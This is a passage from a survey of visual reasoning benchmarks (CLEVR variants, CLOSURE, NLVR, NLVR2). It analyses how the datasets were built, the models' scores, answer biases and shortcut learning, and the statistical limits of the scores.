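IEP beat the attention model by 16 points on A but by only 5 on B, where it was no better at questions about shape or colour. Johnson and colleagues did not find this surprising, because training without red cubes does little to teach a model that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. The red spheres in the training data provide some evidence, but evidently not enough. Further training on B mostly replaced one bias with another, since accuracy on A then fell to roughly the earlier accuracy on B.

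NS-VQA had the highest score on A and the lowest on B. Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the vision network, which had learned to recognise shape partly by colour. When they gave a separate shape recogniser grey-scale pictures, accuracy on B rose to 98.4% without any training on B. The program-running part had worked correctly, but the fix required the designers to know in advance that colour was the misleading cue.

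Perez and colleagues partly remedied this by adjusting FiLM's scales and shifts. To handle "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added the values for cyan spheres to those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The method applied to a third of the questions in B, and accuracy on these rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. FiLM had partly separated colour from shape, but it did not make full use of this separation when it processed questions in the usual way.

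CoGenT changes only colours, so it does not test whether a model understands "left" or "behind".

### CLEVR-Humans: people's own questions

For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues replaced CLEVR's template questions with ones that crowd workers wrote about the same images. They asked for questions that would be hard for a smart robot and could be answered from CLEVR's list of answers. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers dropped any question that a majority got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

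Some of the questions only reword CLEVR's, but others involve reflections, partly hidden objects, or what would remain if someone removed all the cubes. People also use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's geometric rule, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly can still give the wrong answer.

| System | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, no further training | CLEVR-Humans, after further training |
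|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (blind) | 46.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Attention model | 73.2 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| IEP (18,000 programs) | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |

Little of the progress on CLEVR carried over directly to questions written by people. MAC was 25.7 points ahead of the attention model on CLEVR but only 7.0 points ahead on these questions. Further training raised MAC's score by 24 points and the blind LSTM's by 9, so most of MAC's gain probably came from something other than learning which answers are common.

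NS-VQA, which had the best score on CLEVR, reached only about 67% after further training. Both NS-VQA and IEP must express every question with a fixed list of functions. Johnson and colleagues point out that no function on the list can find the object with a unique shape. FiLM and MAC, which have no such list, adapted better. Hudson and Manning found that many of MAC's remaining errors involved skills absent from CLEVR's questions, such as judging stability or relative distance.

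### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new places

A low score on CLEVR-Humans could be due to unfamiliar words. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) ruled this out by using only CLEVR's own vocabulary, functions and images. CLEVR identifies objects with spatial phrases, such as "left of the sphere", and matching phrases, such as "the same size as the sphere". Its templates allow spatial phrases in many places but matching phrases in only a few. The researchers built seven tests of 3,600 questions each by putting matching phrases where CLEVR never has them.

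These are the average accuracies of systems trained on ordinary CLEVR:

| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: spatial phrase inside a matching phrase | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Existence: matching phrase inside a spatial phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Comparison: matching phrase and simple description | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| Comparison: matching phrase and spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 |
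| Attribute: spatial "and" matching phrase | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Counting: simple description "or" matching phrase | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| Counting: spatial "or" matching phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 |

On six of the seven tests, MAC's accuracy was 15% to 35% lower than on the most similar CLEVR questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the comparison tests, its scores there correspond to a chance-corrected accuracy of about 0.3. MAC's 63.7% accuracy on the "and" questions had a standard deviation of 25 points across training runs, so the same model trained on the same data could learn very different things.

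This version of NS-VQA learned only the translation from question to program, so its failures on "and" and "or" must come from that step. Even when Bahdanau and colleagues gave IEP the true program, its modules scored only 44.8% and 47.9% on the two counting tests. The modules had come to depend on their usual order, although a modular design is meant to let the parts be rearranged. Redesigned modules that passed each other short lists of numbers instead of whole grids scored 91.5% and 88.6%.

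The researchers then added 36 examples of each new combination to the training data. When trained with programs for these examples, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. MAC, which received only answers, improved to between 80.7% and 99.0%.

### Learned reasoning, or mastery of one generator?

Hudson and Manning regard MAC's results as evidence that a network can learn to reason in steps from answers alone. Besides its overall score, they cite its accuracy when trained on a tenth of the questions, which was 85.5%, compared with 49.0–54.9% for the other leading models. They also give examples in which its attention moves through the objects in the right order, such as from a green ball to the red cylinder left of it and then to a yellow cylinder. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* argues instead for building the reasoning into the system. A survey, *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), agrees that NS-VQA's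 score shows the value of explicit symbolic structure, but only where the pictures are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined.

Sceptics emphasise how narrow the benchmark is. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* that models can overfit to CLEVR's small variety of objects. The questions are also less varied than their number suggests. NS-VQA scored 74.4% starting from one sample program for each of the 90 question families, 89.5% with two and 99.8% with three. A few examples of each template were enough for it to learn to interpret the questions, though it also needed many answers to train on.

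Another experiment with IEP supports the same conclusion. When IEP was trained only on questions from families with short programs, it scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, where the attention model scored 64.3%. IEP's program generator had learned to produce short programs, so it left out steps that the longer questions required.

The evidence favours a position between these two. The systems did learn procedures that work on pictures they had never seen, and a few dozen examples were often enough to extend them to a new combination. But people who understand "the same size as" and "or" do not need 36 examples to combine them. The CLEVR team warned that accuracy "is not an end goal in itself" and advised using other benchmarks as well. Later results supported this advice, as FiLM and MAC scored close to chance on the photographs of NLVR2.

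### Current models and CLEVR as training data

General-purpose VLMs can now answer most CLEVR questions without special training. *NePTune* (2025) reports 90.25% zero-shot accuracy for InternVL2.5, an open VLM, which is close to the human figure but below all four specialised systems. The NePTune system, which combines the same VLM with symbolic programs, reached 92.65%. ViperGPT, an earlier system that also answers questions by writing programs, reached only 36.05%, so using programs does not guarantee a good score.

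"Zero-shot" is a weaker guarantee that a VLM hasn't seen the test material than it was for the older systems. CLEVR has been public since 2016, so developers may have included its pictures or questions in their training data. CoGenT has a similar problem, because a model trained on pictures from the web has probably seen red cubes.

Some developers train on CLEVR deliberately. It suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Chen, Li and colleagues used this method in their R1-V project. The project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, links to training sets whose names identify them as CoGenT's Condition A. According to *R1-V*, a model with 2 billion parameters outperformed one with 72 billion on tests outside its training distribution after 100 training steps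 costing $2.62.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalizes to new kinds of data better than training on worked examples, which sometimes does better on familiar data. A model trained on CLEVR by either method can no longer be tested on it zero-shot. *Reason-RFT* (2025) found that performance on a visual task declined as the share of examples from related tasks in the initial training data fell. A CLEVR score for a current VLM is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers disclose whether they trained it on CLEVR or on data made with the same generator.

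## NLVR: human sentences about simple drawn shapes

Systems that had mastered CLEVR's template questions did much worse on questions written by people. *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning corpus (NLVR), which consists entirely of sentences people wrote about pictures even plainer than CLEVR's.

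### One sentence, three boxes

Each item pairs one sentence with one picture, and the model has to decide whether the sentence is true of the picture. The picture shows three grey boxes side by side, each holding one to eight flat shapes that don't overlap. Each shape is a black, blue or yellow triangle, square or circle in one of three sizes. Half of the generated pictures are "scatter" pictures, with shapes anywhere in the boxes. The other half are "tower" pictures, which contain only squares, stacked up to four high.

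One tower sentence states that two towers are equally tall but have bases of different colours. To check it, a model has to count the blocks in each tower, find two towers of the same height and compare their bottom blocks. A typical scatter sentence is "there is exactly one black triangle not touching the edge".

The drawings are flat and the shapes have no fronts, so a model never has to judge depth or choose a frame of reference. "Above" means higher up in the box. Most of the difficulty lies in the sentences, as Suhr and colleagues intended. They used only a few colours and shapes because people shown many tend to write about differences in colour and shape. People shown this smaller set wrote sentences with a more complex structure.

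### Why the writers saw four pictures

Suhr and colleagues used contrastive collection, in which people write a sentence that is true of some pictures and false of similar ones. It worked like this:

1. A program draws two random pictures of the same type, A and B.
2. It makes picture C by redistributing A's shapes among the three boxes, and picture D by doing the same with B's.
3. An annotator writes one sentence that is true of A and B and false of C and D. The sentence may not refer to the pictures by letter or to the order of the boxes.

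The NLVR team's conference slides, *Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (2017), show four pictures with the example sentence "There is a box with 3 items of all 3 different colors". The sentence is true of the first two pictures and false of the other two.

This procedure blocks the text-only shortcut, because a system that sees only the sentence has to give the same answer for all four pictures, and so gets two right and two wrong. In CLEVR, a long description was a clue that no such object existed, but length is not a clue in NLVR because the writer made every sentence true of two of the four pictures.

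The reshuffling also prevents a second shortcut, checking only whether the objects in the sentence are present. A and C contain the same shapes, so a sentence that depends only on which shapes are there is either true of both or false of both, and the task allows neither. *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language* (Zhou, Suhr and Artzi, 2017) gives "there is a blue triangle" as an example of a trivial sentence that the reshuffling discourages. Total counts can't distinguish the pictures either, since if A has five yellow squares, so does C. The two pictures can differ only in how the shapes are arranged, so the writers had to describe the arrangement.

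Many NLVR sentences, however, are about grouping, which is spatial in a weaker sense than "left of" or "above". To check the sentence about three items of three colours, for example, a model has to identify which shapes share a box, but not where they are inside it.

### From 3,962 sentences to 92,244 examples

The writers completed 3,974 tasks, each of which gave four pairs of a sentence and a picture, for a total of 15,896 pairs. Annotators then judged each pair again, with the boxes in random order. Their label differed from the writer's intended label in 8.2% of cases. Suhr and colleagues dropped 522 pairs that the annotators found nonsensical or disagreed about too much, which left 15,374.

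The sentences don't mention the order of the boxes, so rearranging the boxes cannot change whether a sentence is true. Three boxes can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the 15,374 pairs yield 6 × 15,374 = 92,244 examples.

The relabelling probably also explains why "true" is the right answer 56% of the time rather than 50%, since a writer can easily produce a sentence that accidentally fits a picture it was meant to exclude.

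The public test set has 5,940 examples, according to a corrected count by Wu, Brantley and Artzi (2024), in *A Surprising Failure?*. That is only 990 distinct pairs, built from 266 sentences, and it affects how precisely the test can measure a model. For an accuracy a on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 60% accuracy, 5,940 independent items would give a margin of ±1.2 points. But a model that gives the same answer for all six orders of a pair has in effect answered one question, and with 990 questions the margin is ±3.1 points. It can be wider still, because a model that misreads a sentence may fail on several of its four pictures. If models always got all of a sentence's pictures right or all of them wrong, the margin would be ±5.9 points. A difference of two or three points between separately published NLVR scores is therefore hard to distinguish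 from sampling error.

### How much of NLVR is spatial

Suhr and colleagues analysed 200 sentences from the development set, the data reserved for tuning models. They found spatial relations in 66% of them, compared with 42.5% of questions about photographs in an early VQA dataset. Of the 200 NLVR sentences, 66% contained an exact number, 16% a range such as "at least two", 88% a claim that something exists and 9.5% a negation. These categories overlap heavily. For example, "There is one tower with a yellow block above a yellow block" involves a spatial relation, a number and a colour, so a model that gets it wrong may have miscounted rather than misjudged the spatial relation.

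The sentences are also less varied than their number suggests. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, replaced words such as "yellow", "square" and "3" with general labels for colour, shape and number. About 200 of the resulting patterns covered roughly half of the training examples. They wrote programs by hand for 106 patterns and answered "true" for any sentence that fitted none of them. This method scored 66.3% on the public test when given each scene as a list of shapes.

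### What the 2017 systems scored

NLVR supplies such a list for every picture, so researchers can test language understanding separately from vision. These are the accuracies in per cent that Suhr and colleagues obtained on the public test set:

| System | What it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | nothing | 56.2 |
| Text only | sentence | 57.2 |
| Image only | picture | 56.1 |
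| CNN+RNN | sentence and picture | 58.0 |
| Neural module network | sentence and picture | 66.1 |
| Maximum-entropy classifier | sentence and list of shapes | 67.7 |

People score about 95.4%. The two systems that saw only the sentence or only the picture did about as well as always giving the same answer, so the collection method had worked. CNN+RNN, which simply combines the picture and the sentence, scored less than two points higher than always giving the same answer.

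The best image system was a neural module network, which, like IEP, assembles small modules to suit each sentence. It scored 98.4% on its training data but 63.1% on the development set, so it had largely memorised the examples. It scored 62.0% on a second test set, which Suhr and colleagues keep unreleased. The four-point difference between its scores on the public and unreleased test sets may be little more than sampling error, since the sets are the same size and come from the same procedure. When researchers later trained FiLM and MAC on NLVR, the models scored 62.2% and 57.6% on the public test, despite their near-perfect scores on CLEVR.

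The maximum-entropy classifier, a simple statistical model, uses combinations of phrases in the sentence and facts about the scene. Some of these facts are properties, such as whether a shape touches a wall. Others are counts, such as the number of black triangles, which the classifier matches with numbers in the sentence. When Suhr and colleagues removed the counting features but kept the property features, accuracy on the development set fell from 68.0% to 57.7%. Always answering "true" scores 55.3% there, so about ten of the classifier's thirteen points above that baseline depended on counting. A score in the high sixties is therefore weak evidence of spatial reasoning.

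### Right on one picture, right on all four

Goldman and colleagues built a semantic parser for NLVR that translates each sentence into a program and runs it on the list of shapes. The training data contained no programs, only the labels "true" and "false". Learning from labels alone is difficult because a wrong program still returns the right label about half the time. For "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", a program that ignores the circle will often return the right label.

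Goldman and colleagues therefore rewarded a program only if it gave the right label for all four of a sentence's pictures. This cuts the chance of a random success from 1/2 to 1/2⁴ = 1/16. With this rule the parser reached 85.7% accuracy on the development set, compared with 58.2% when they rewarded each picture separately.

They applied the same idea to scoring by measuring consistency, the share of sentences for which a model is right on every paired picture. Their parser reached 84.0% accuracy and 65.0% consistency on the public test. With four pictures per sentence, randomly distributed errors would have given a consistency of about 0.84⁴, or 50%. The higher figure means that the errors clustered on particular sentences, as we would expect if the parser interpreted most sentences correctly and the rest incorrectly. A system that always answers "true" fails on every sentence that is false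 for at least one of its pictures, so its consistency is close to zero even though its accuracy is 56%.

Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, raised the scores to 86.3% and 71.0%. They redesigned the programming language and rewarded the parser for interpreting a phrase such as "yellow object above a black object" the same way in different sentences.

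Goldman and colleagues report that their parser did well on sentences with spatial relations but struggled with the sizes of shapes, which are rarer in the training data. About half of the errors they examined involved an object with several descriptions or with one description nested inside another.

Vision adds some difficulty, though perhaps less than the language does. *Object Ordering with Bidirectional Matchings for Visual Reasoning* (2018) describes a network that scored 73.9% with the lists of shapes and 69.7% with the pictures. Even with the lists, which gave it perfect information about the shapes, it scored more than 20 points below people.

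### GPT-4V, Gemini Pro and a model that kept answering "true"

Around the start of 2024, Wu and colleagues tested three general-purpose VLMs on the public test set: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro and IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters. None had been trained specifically for the task. The researchers tried 14 prompts each for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro and eight for IDEFICS on a sample of 100 test examples, then used the best one, so a badly chosen prompt probably doesn't explain the low scores.

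The first column of figures below gives the accuracies they report. The others are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "true" answers | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59.9 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 52.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 49.9 | 16.1 | 19.8 | 88.5 | 54.1 |
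| IDEFICS | 55.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 | 50.0 |

IDEFICS answered "true" to all but 114 of the 5,940 examples. Its accuracy of 55.9% is almost exactly the share of examples for which "true" is correct. The model was as likely to answer "true" when the sentence was false as when it was true, so its score reflects no ability to tell the two apart.

Gemini Pro instead usually answered "false", and because most items are true, it had the lowest accuracy of the three. But it answered "true" to 19.8% of the true items and only 11.5% of the false ones, so its answers carried a little information about which items were true, while IDEFICS's carried none. Ranking the two models by accuracy therefore puts them in the wrong order. The mean in the last column, known as balanced accuracy, corrects this because a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%.

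Corrected for a 50% chance level, GPT-4V scores (0.599 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.20, while people score 0.91. If the baseline is instead always answering "true", GPT-4V's score falls to (0.599 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562), or about 0.08. Its accuracy is 3.7 points above that baseline, only slightly more than the ±3.1-point margin of error for 990 distinct pairs.

Adding five solved examples to the prompt did not help much. GPT-4V fell to 58.0% and Gemini Pro rose to 51.5%. IDEFICS fell to 45.1% and answered "false" to 76% of the items, so its earlier preference for "true" evidently depended on the prompt. Training IDEFICS on NLVR's training set brought it to 59.7%, about level with GPT-4V. A specialised system from 2021 had already reached 78.3%.

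### Constant answers on other true/false tests

Other VLMs have similar biases. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that a bias towards "yes" appears in many kinds of two-way tasks, and that several common benchmarks target it. Researchers have tentatively blamed unbalanced training data, but according to the paper they have not studied the mechanism adequately.

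*IllusionBench+* (2025), a benchmark of visual illusions, measures this bias as the share of a model's errors on true/false items that are wrong "true" answers. A value near 0.5 means the errors are balanced, near 1 means the model leans towards "true", and near 0 means it leans towards "false". Several open models, including CogVLM and LLaVA-v1.5, leaned strongly towards "true". Applied to the counts from NLVR, the measure gives 0.98 for IDEFICS, 0.52 for GPT-4V and 0.10 for Gemini Pro.

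A balance of "yes" and "no" answers doesn't show that a model is accurate, since random guessing would also produce one. A shift away from "yes" doesn't necessarily show better perception either. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2VL and Qwen2.5VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test with paired questions and paired images, even when the correct answer was "no". After further training, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning, but it could also be a new bias towards "no". Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" items would help to distinguish the two.

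### Newer models

No NLVR scores appear to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026, and the 2024 results are a poor guide to how these models would perform. The closest recent evidence comes from an easier task. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five open models on left, right, above and below, using computer-generated pictures of squares and other shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B answered essentially every question correctly, and Gemma-3-4b scored 98–99%. Pixtral-12B, the largest of the five, scored 55%.

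Small models can thus handle a single relation between drawn shapes, but this does not show how well they would do on NLVR, whose sentences combine such relations with counting, grouping and negation. The 2017 parsers failed mainly on complex sentences. As with CLEVR, newer models may have been trained on the public test set, which Wu and colleagues could not check for GPT-4V or Gemini Pro. The unreleased test set avoids this problem, but researchers have to submit their model to the NLVR team to be scored on it.

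*lilGym* (2022) reuses NLVR's sentences in a task where a model adds and removes shapes to make a sentence true or false. After NLVR, Suhr and her colleagues moved on to photographs. They could not rearrange the objects in these, so they had to find another way to get similar pictures with different arrangements.

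## NLVR2: the same task with pairs of photographs

NLVR2 keeps NLVR's task of judging whether a sentence is true, but replaces the drawn boxes with two photographs shown side by side. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which has 107,292 examples made from 29,680 sentences and 127,502 images. The systems that had scored very high on CLEVR did little better than guessing on NLVR2. Current VLMs come close to the human score, but only about half of the sentences contain a spatial relation.

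### Finding photographs that resemble each other

A sentence can only draw out fine differences if the pictures are similar to begin with. The researchers could not generate similar photographs, so they searched for them:

1. They chose 124 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that tend to appear in busy scenes. Acorns, for example, often appear with other acorns, while a sea wall is almost always alone.
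2. They searched Google Images for phrases such as "group of cups" or "beagles eating", and used its similar-images tool to collect up to 16 photographs that resembled a result.
3. Crowd workers removed unsuitable photographs and marked dull ones, such as a single object on a plain background. The best eight formed a set.
4. A program split each set at random into four pairs. A writer chose two of the pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of both and false of the other two.
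5. A worker, usually a different one, judged the sentence against each pair separately. The researchers dropped any example on which this judgement differed from the writer's.

NLVR2 uses the contrastive writing task from NLVR, with a pair of photographs in place of the three boxes. The pairs encourage writers to compare the two images. For example, one wrote that the left image has twice as many dogs as the right one and that at least two dogs in total are standing.

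The checking step removed 8.5% of the examples for disagreement, leaving each sentence with an average of 3.6 pairs instead of four. The public test set has 6,967 examples from 1,995 sentences, and a second, unreleased test set is almost the same size.

### The control that photographs took away

In NLVR, the true and false pictures contained the same shapes, so a writer had to describe how they were arranged. An image search cannot guarantee that the photographs contain the same objects. If both chosen pairs show a cup and the other two don't, the writer can separate them with "there is a cup."

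Suhr and colleagues told writers to avoid such sentences. In a sample of 100 sentences, 13 broke the guidelines, most often by naming an object that was missing from the false pairs. One sentence in the dataset describes at least two golf balls near a hole with a flagpole in it. A model can reject a pair of photographs with no hole and no flagpole without judging whether any balls are near a hole. Suhr and colleagues point out that a model must still check the numbers and positions when the objects are there. But if every false pair lacks a named object, a model that answers "true" whenever it finds all the named objects will be right on every pair without that check.

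If this rule works for 13% of the sentences and does no better than guessing on the rest, it scores about 57% (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5). Object presence can therefore account for only a small part of a high score.

Counting is a larger problem for measuring spatial reasoning. Photographs, unlike NLVR's reshuffled boxes, usually differ in how many things they show, so a writer can separate the pairs by number alone. "There are at most 3 water buffalos in the image pair" is an acceptable NLVR2 sentence, even though its truth doesn't depend on where the buffalo are.

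### How much of NLVR2 is spatial

Suhr and colleagues analysed 800 sentences from the development set and compared them with 200 from NLVR. The figures are the percentages of sentences that contain each kind of content, and a sentence can contain more than one kind.

| Content | NLVR2 | NLVR | Example from NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 49.0 | 66.0 | a stylus near a laptop |
| Exact number | 41.1 | 66.0 | six rolls of paper towels in a package |
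| Coordination | 33.3 | 17.0 | one wolf in each image, and snow in both |
| Range | 23.6 | 16.0 | no more than two cheetahs |
| Claim about every member of a group | 16.8 | 7.5 | a bird on top of each fence post |
| Negation | 9.6 | 9.5 | a dog's front paws not touching the ground |
| Comparison | 8.0 | 3.0 | more birds in one image than in the other |

The total score therefore doesn't measure spatial reasoning alone. A model that judged every sentence without a spatial relation correctly and guessed on the rest would score 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 75%, which is roughly what the best systems of 2019 achieved.

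*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, lists four things that NLVR2 measures: reasoning about quantities, logical composition, comparison across images, and grounding in the pictures. It does not list spatial relations separately.

The word "left" can also refer to a whole photograph. In a subset of 200 sentences, 26.5% referred explicitly to the left or right image. To follow such a reference, a model needs to know which photograph is which, but it doesn't have to relate two objects in a scene.

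When NLVR2 does test spatial relations, it includes some that depend on which way things face. CLEVR and NLVR could not test these because their shapes have no fronts. NLVR2's sentences describe a vulture facing left, two trains travelling in the same direction and dogs standing face to face.

### Near chance in 2018

The table shows the accuracies (in per cent) that Suhr and colleagues obtained, along with consistency. Consistency is the share of sentences for which a system gets every example containing that sentence right.

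| System | Accuracy, public test | Accuracy, unreleased test | Consistency, public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 51.1 | 51.4 | 4.2 |
| Text only | 51.1 | 51.4 | 4.2 |
| Photographs only | 51.9 | 51.9 | 7.4 |
| CNN+RNN | 52.4 | 53.2 | 11.0 |
| FiLM | 52.1 | 53.0 | 9.8 |
| MAC | 51.4 | 51.2 | 11.4 |
| Maximum-entropy classifier | 54.8 | 53.5 | 11.5 |
| People | 96.3 | 96.1 | – |

FiLM and MAC, which had scored about 98% and 99% on CLEVR, beat always giving the same answer by at most about one percentage point, a difference within sampling error. MAC scored 87.4% on its training data, so it could memorise the examples, but it learned almost nothing that carried over to new ones.

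The best system was again a simple classifier based on counting, which ran an object detector on the photographs and matched the number of detected objects with the numbers in the sentence. On the public test, it scored less than four points higher than always giving the same answer.

Part of the explanation may be how FiLM and MAC received the pictures. The researchers joined the two photographs and shrank the result to 224 × 224 pixels, so each photograph became a strip 112 pixels wide. The systems also had only 86,373 training examples, against roughly 700,000 in CLEVR, and a far larger vocabulary to learn from them.

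The human score is an estimate based on the extra judgements that workers gave on the development and test examples. It was 93.1% before the researchers removed the examples with the most disagreement.

### What consistency adds

If a model has accuracy a and its errors are random, its consistency on sentences with n pairs is aⁿ. With four pairs, guessing gives a consistency of 0.5⁴ = 6.25%, and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

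These figures are slightly too low for the real test, because the public set averages only 3.49 pairs per sentence. Using 3.49 as the exponent gives the minimum figure expected if errors are random, since sentences with fewer pairs raise the average more than sentences with four pairs lower it. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Case | Accuracy | Expected with four pairs | Expected minimum, public test | Reported consistency |
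|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 | 8.9 | – |
| MAC | 51.4 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| FiLM | 52.1 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| LXMERT, retrained | 71.3 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Hypothetical model | 75.0 | 31.6 | 36.6 | – |

The consistency of FiLM and MAC is about what random guessing would produce, so it isn't evidence that either system understood some of the sentences. Suhr and colleagues call it relatively high, and it is higher than the consistency of always answering "true", which gets every pair right only for sentences whose false pairs were all removed during checking.

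The LXMERT figures come from *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues, 2021). LXMERT is a 2019 VLM that its developers first trained on large collections of captions and questions about photographs. Shevchenko and colleagues retrained it with the public code and got somewhat lower accuracy than its developers had. LXMERT's consistency is only a few points above the minimum for random errors.

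Goldman and colleagues' parser for NLVR, by contrast, scored about 15 points above the figure expected if errors were random. With LXMERT, a correct answer on one pair does little to predict a correct answer on the next. LXMERT may often have relied on something other than the sentence's full meaning, but it also had to recognise objects in photographs of varying difficulty, whereas the parser worked from perfect lists of shapes.

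### Do the photographs give the answer away?

As in NLVR, each sentence appears with both labels, so a model cannot predict the label from the text alone, but there is no similar control for the photographs. Writers chose which pairs to make true, and if they favored certain kinds of picture, a model could learn this preference and ignore the sentence. In *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, Suhr and Artzi (2019) looked for signs of this bias.

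Two writers usually worked on each set of eight photographs, so most pairs appear with two different sentences. A few appear more often because they turned up in several sets. If writers chose at random, a pair that appears n times would have the same label every time with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ. These are the counts for the training data:

| Times a pair appears | Number of pairs | Expected with one label throughout | Observed |
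|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,866 | 16,933 (50%) | 21,267 (62.8%) |
| 3 | 345 | 86 (25%) | 128 (37.1%) |
| 4 | 377 | 47 (12.5%) | 103 (27.3%) |

The choices were clearly not random. Suhr and Artzi suspect that writers tended to choose the two pairs that most resembled each other, because similar pairs are easier to describe with one sentence. A model could gain little from this habit, because it is given each pair without the other three.

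Some photographs may also lead writers to one label regardless of the other pairs in the set. Of the pairs that appear four times, 27% have the same label throughout. The share would be about 20% if each pair came from two unrelated sets, with two writers per set, and the writers' preferences depended only on the other pairs in the set. Two writers agree on "true" about 31.4% of the time and on "false" equally often, which gives 2 × 0.314² ≈ 20%. The difference may have another cause, however, because sets that share one pair may also share other pictures.

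To find a worst case, Suhr and Artzi imagined a predictor that ignores the sentence but knows the labels of the development set. For each pair of photographs it gives the most common label. It scores 83.53%, which sounds alarming, but most of this comes from knowing the labels. The development set breaks down as follows:

- 1,120 examples have a pair that appears only once, and the predictor gets all of them right.
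- 3,562 examples have a pair that always has the same label, and it gets all of these right too.
- 2,300 examples have a pair that appears once with each label, and it gets half of them right.

That makes 5,832 correct answers out of 6,982, or 83.5%. If the labels had been random, half of the repeated pairs would still have had matching labels and the same predictor would have scored about 79%, so the bias adds only four or five percentage points.

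The training counts give a more realistic ceiling. If each pair has a favoured label that writers choose with probability q, two writers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This matches the observed 62.8% when q is about 0.75. A predictor that identified every pair's favoured label from the photographs would score about 75% without reading the sentences. LXMERT's published accuracy was 74.5%, so overall accuracy alone could not rule out that LXMERT worked this way.

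Suhr and Artzi used a balanced subset to show that LXMERT and VisualBERT, a similar model, relied little on the writers' habits. Each pair of photographs in the subset appears once with a true sentence and once with a false one, so any predictor that ignores the sentence scores exactly 50%. On the public test, LXMERT's accuracy fell only from 74.5% overall to 73.1% on the subset, and VisualBERT's fell from 67.0% to 65.7%. On the unreleased test, VisualBERT's accuracy did not change and LXMERT's rose slightly.

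Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained one version of LXMERT on NLVR2's photographs without the sentences and another on the sentences without the photographs, and neither did better than chance.

### Small edits to the test

A model can use both the sentence and the photographs and still take shortcuts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested for shortcuts by making small changes to test examples, usually ones that reversed the correct answer. One original sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. The edited versions change the dogs to cats, the number of dogs to three, or the similar colours to different ones. In other cases the researchers kept the sentence and replaced a photograph.

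LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on 994 edited examples. It answered an original example and all of its edits correctly in only 30.1% of cases. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) reports that several models that had clearly beaten LXMERT on the standard test roughly matched it on the edited one, and concludes that these models had exploited gaps in the data.

The result is less informative about spatial reasoning than about NLVR2 scores in general, because Gardner and colleagues mostly changed numbers, objects and properties. Their edits to the chow sentence all keep "face to face". They also did not measure how people do on the edited NLVR2 examples, so some of the 15-point drop could be because those examples are harder. On four other datasets that they edited in the same way, people scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower than on the originals.

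### Scores since 2019

Accuracy on NLVR2 rose quickly once models had extensive pretraining. UNITER, pretrained on far more captions than LXMERT, reached 79.5%. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports up to 93.7% after further training on the task, though on a small validation set rather than the full test set.

General-purpose VLMs now reach this level as well. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Tokens on Demand*, ran four of them on the public test without training them for it:

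| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.8 |
| People | 96.3 |

The benchmark is close to saturated. It still separates these four models, but the best scores only 2.5 points below people, and stronger models have come out since.

Qwen3.5-27B got 6.2% of the examples wrong. Even if all of these errors fell on the 49% of sentences that contain a spatial relation, it would have judged at least 87% of those examples correctly. This doesn't mean it judged the relation correctly each time, because a count or a missing object can also determine the answer.

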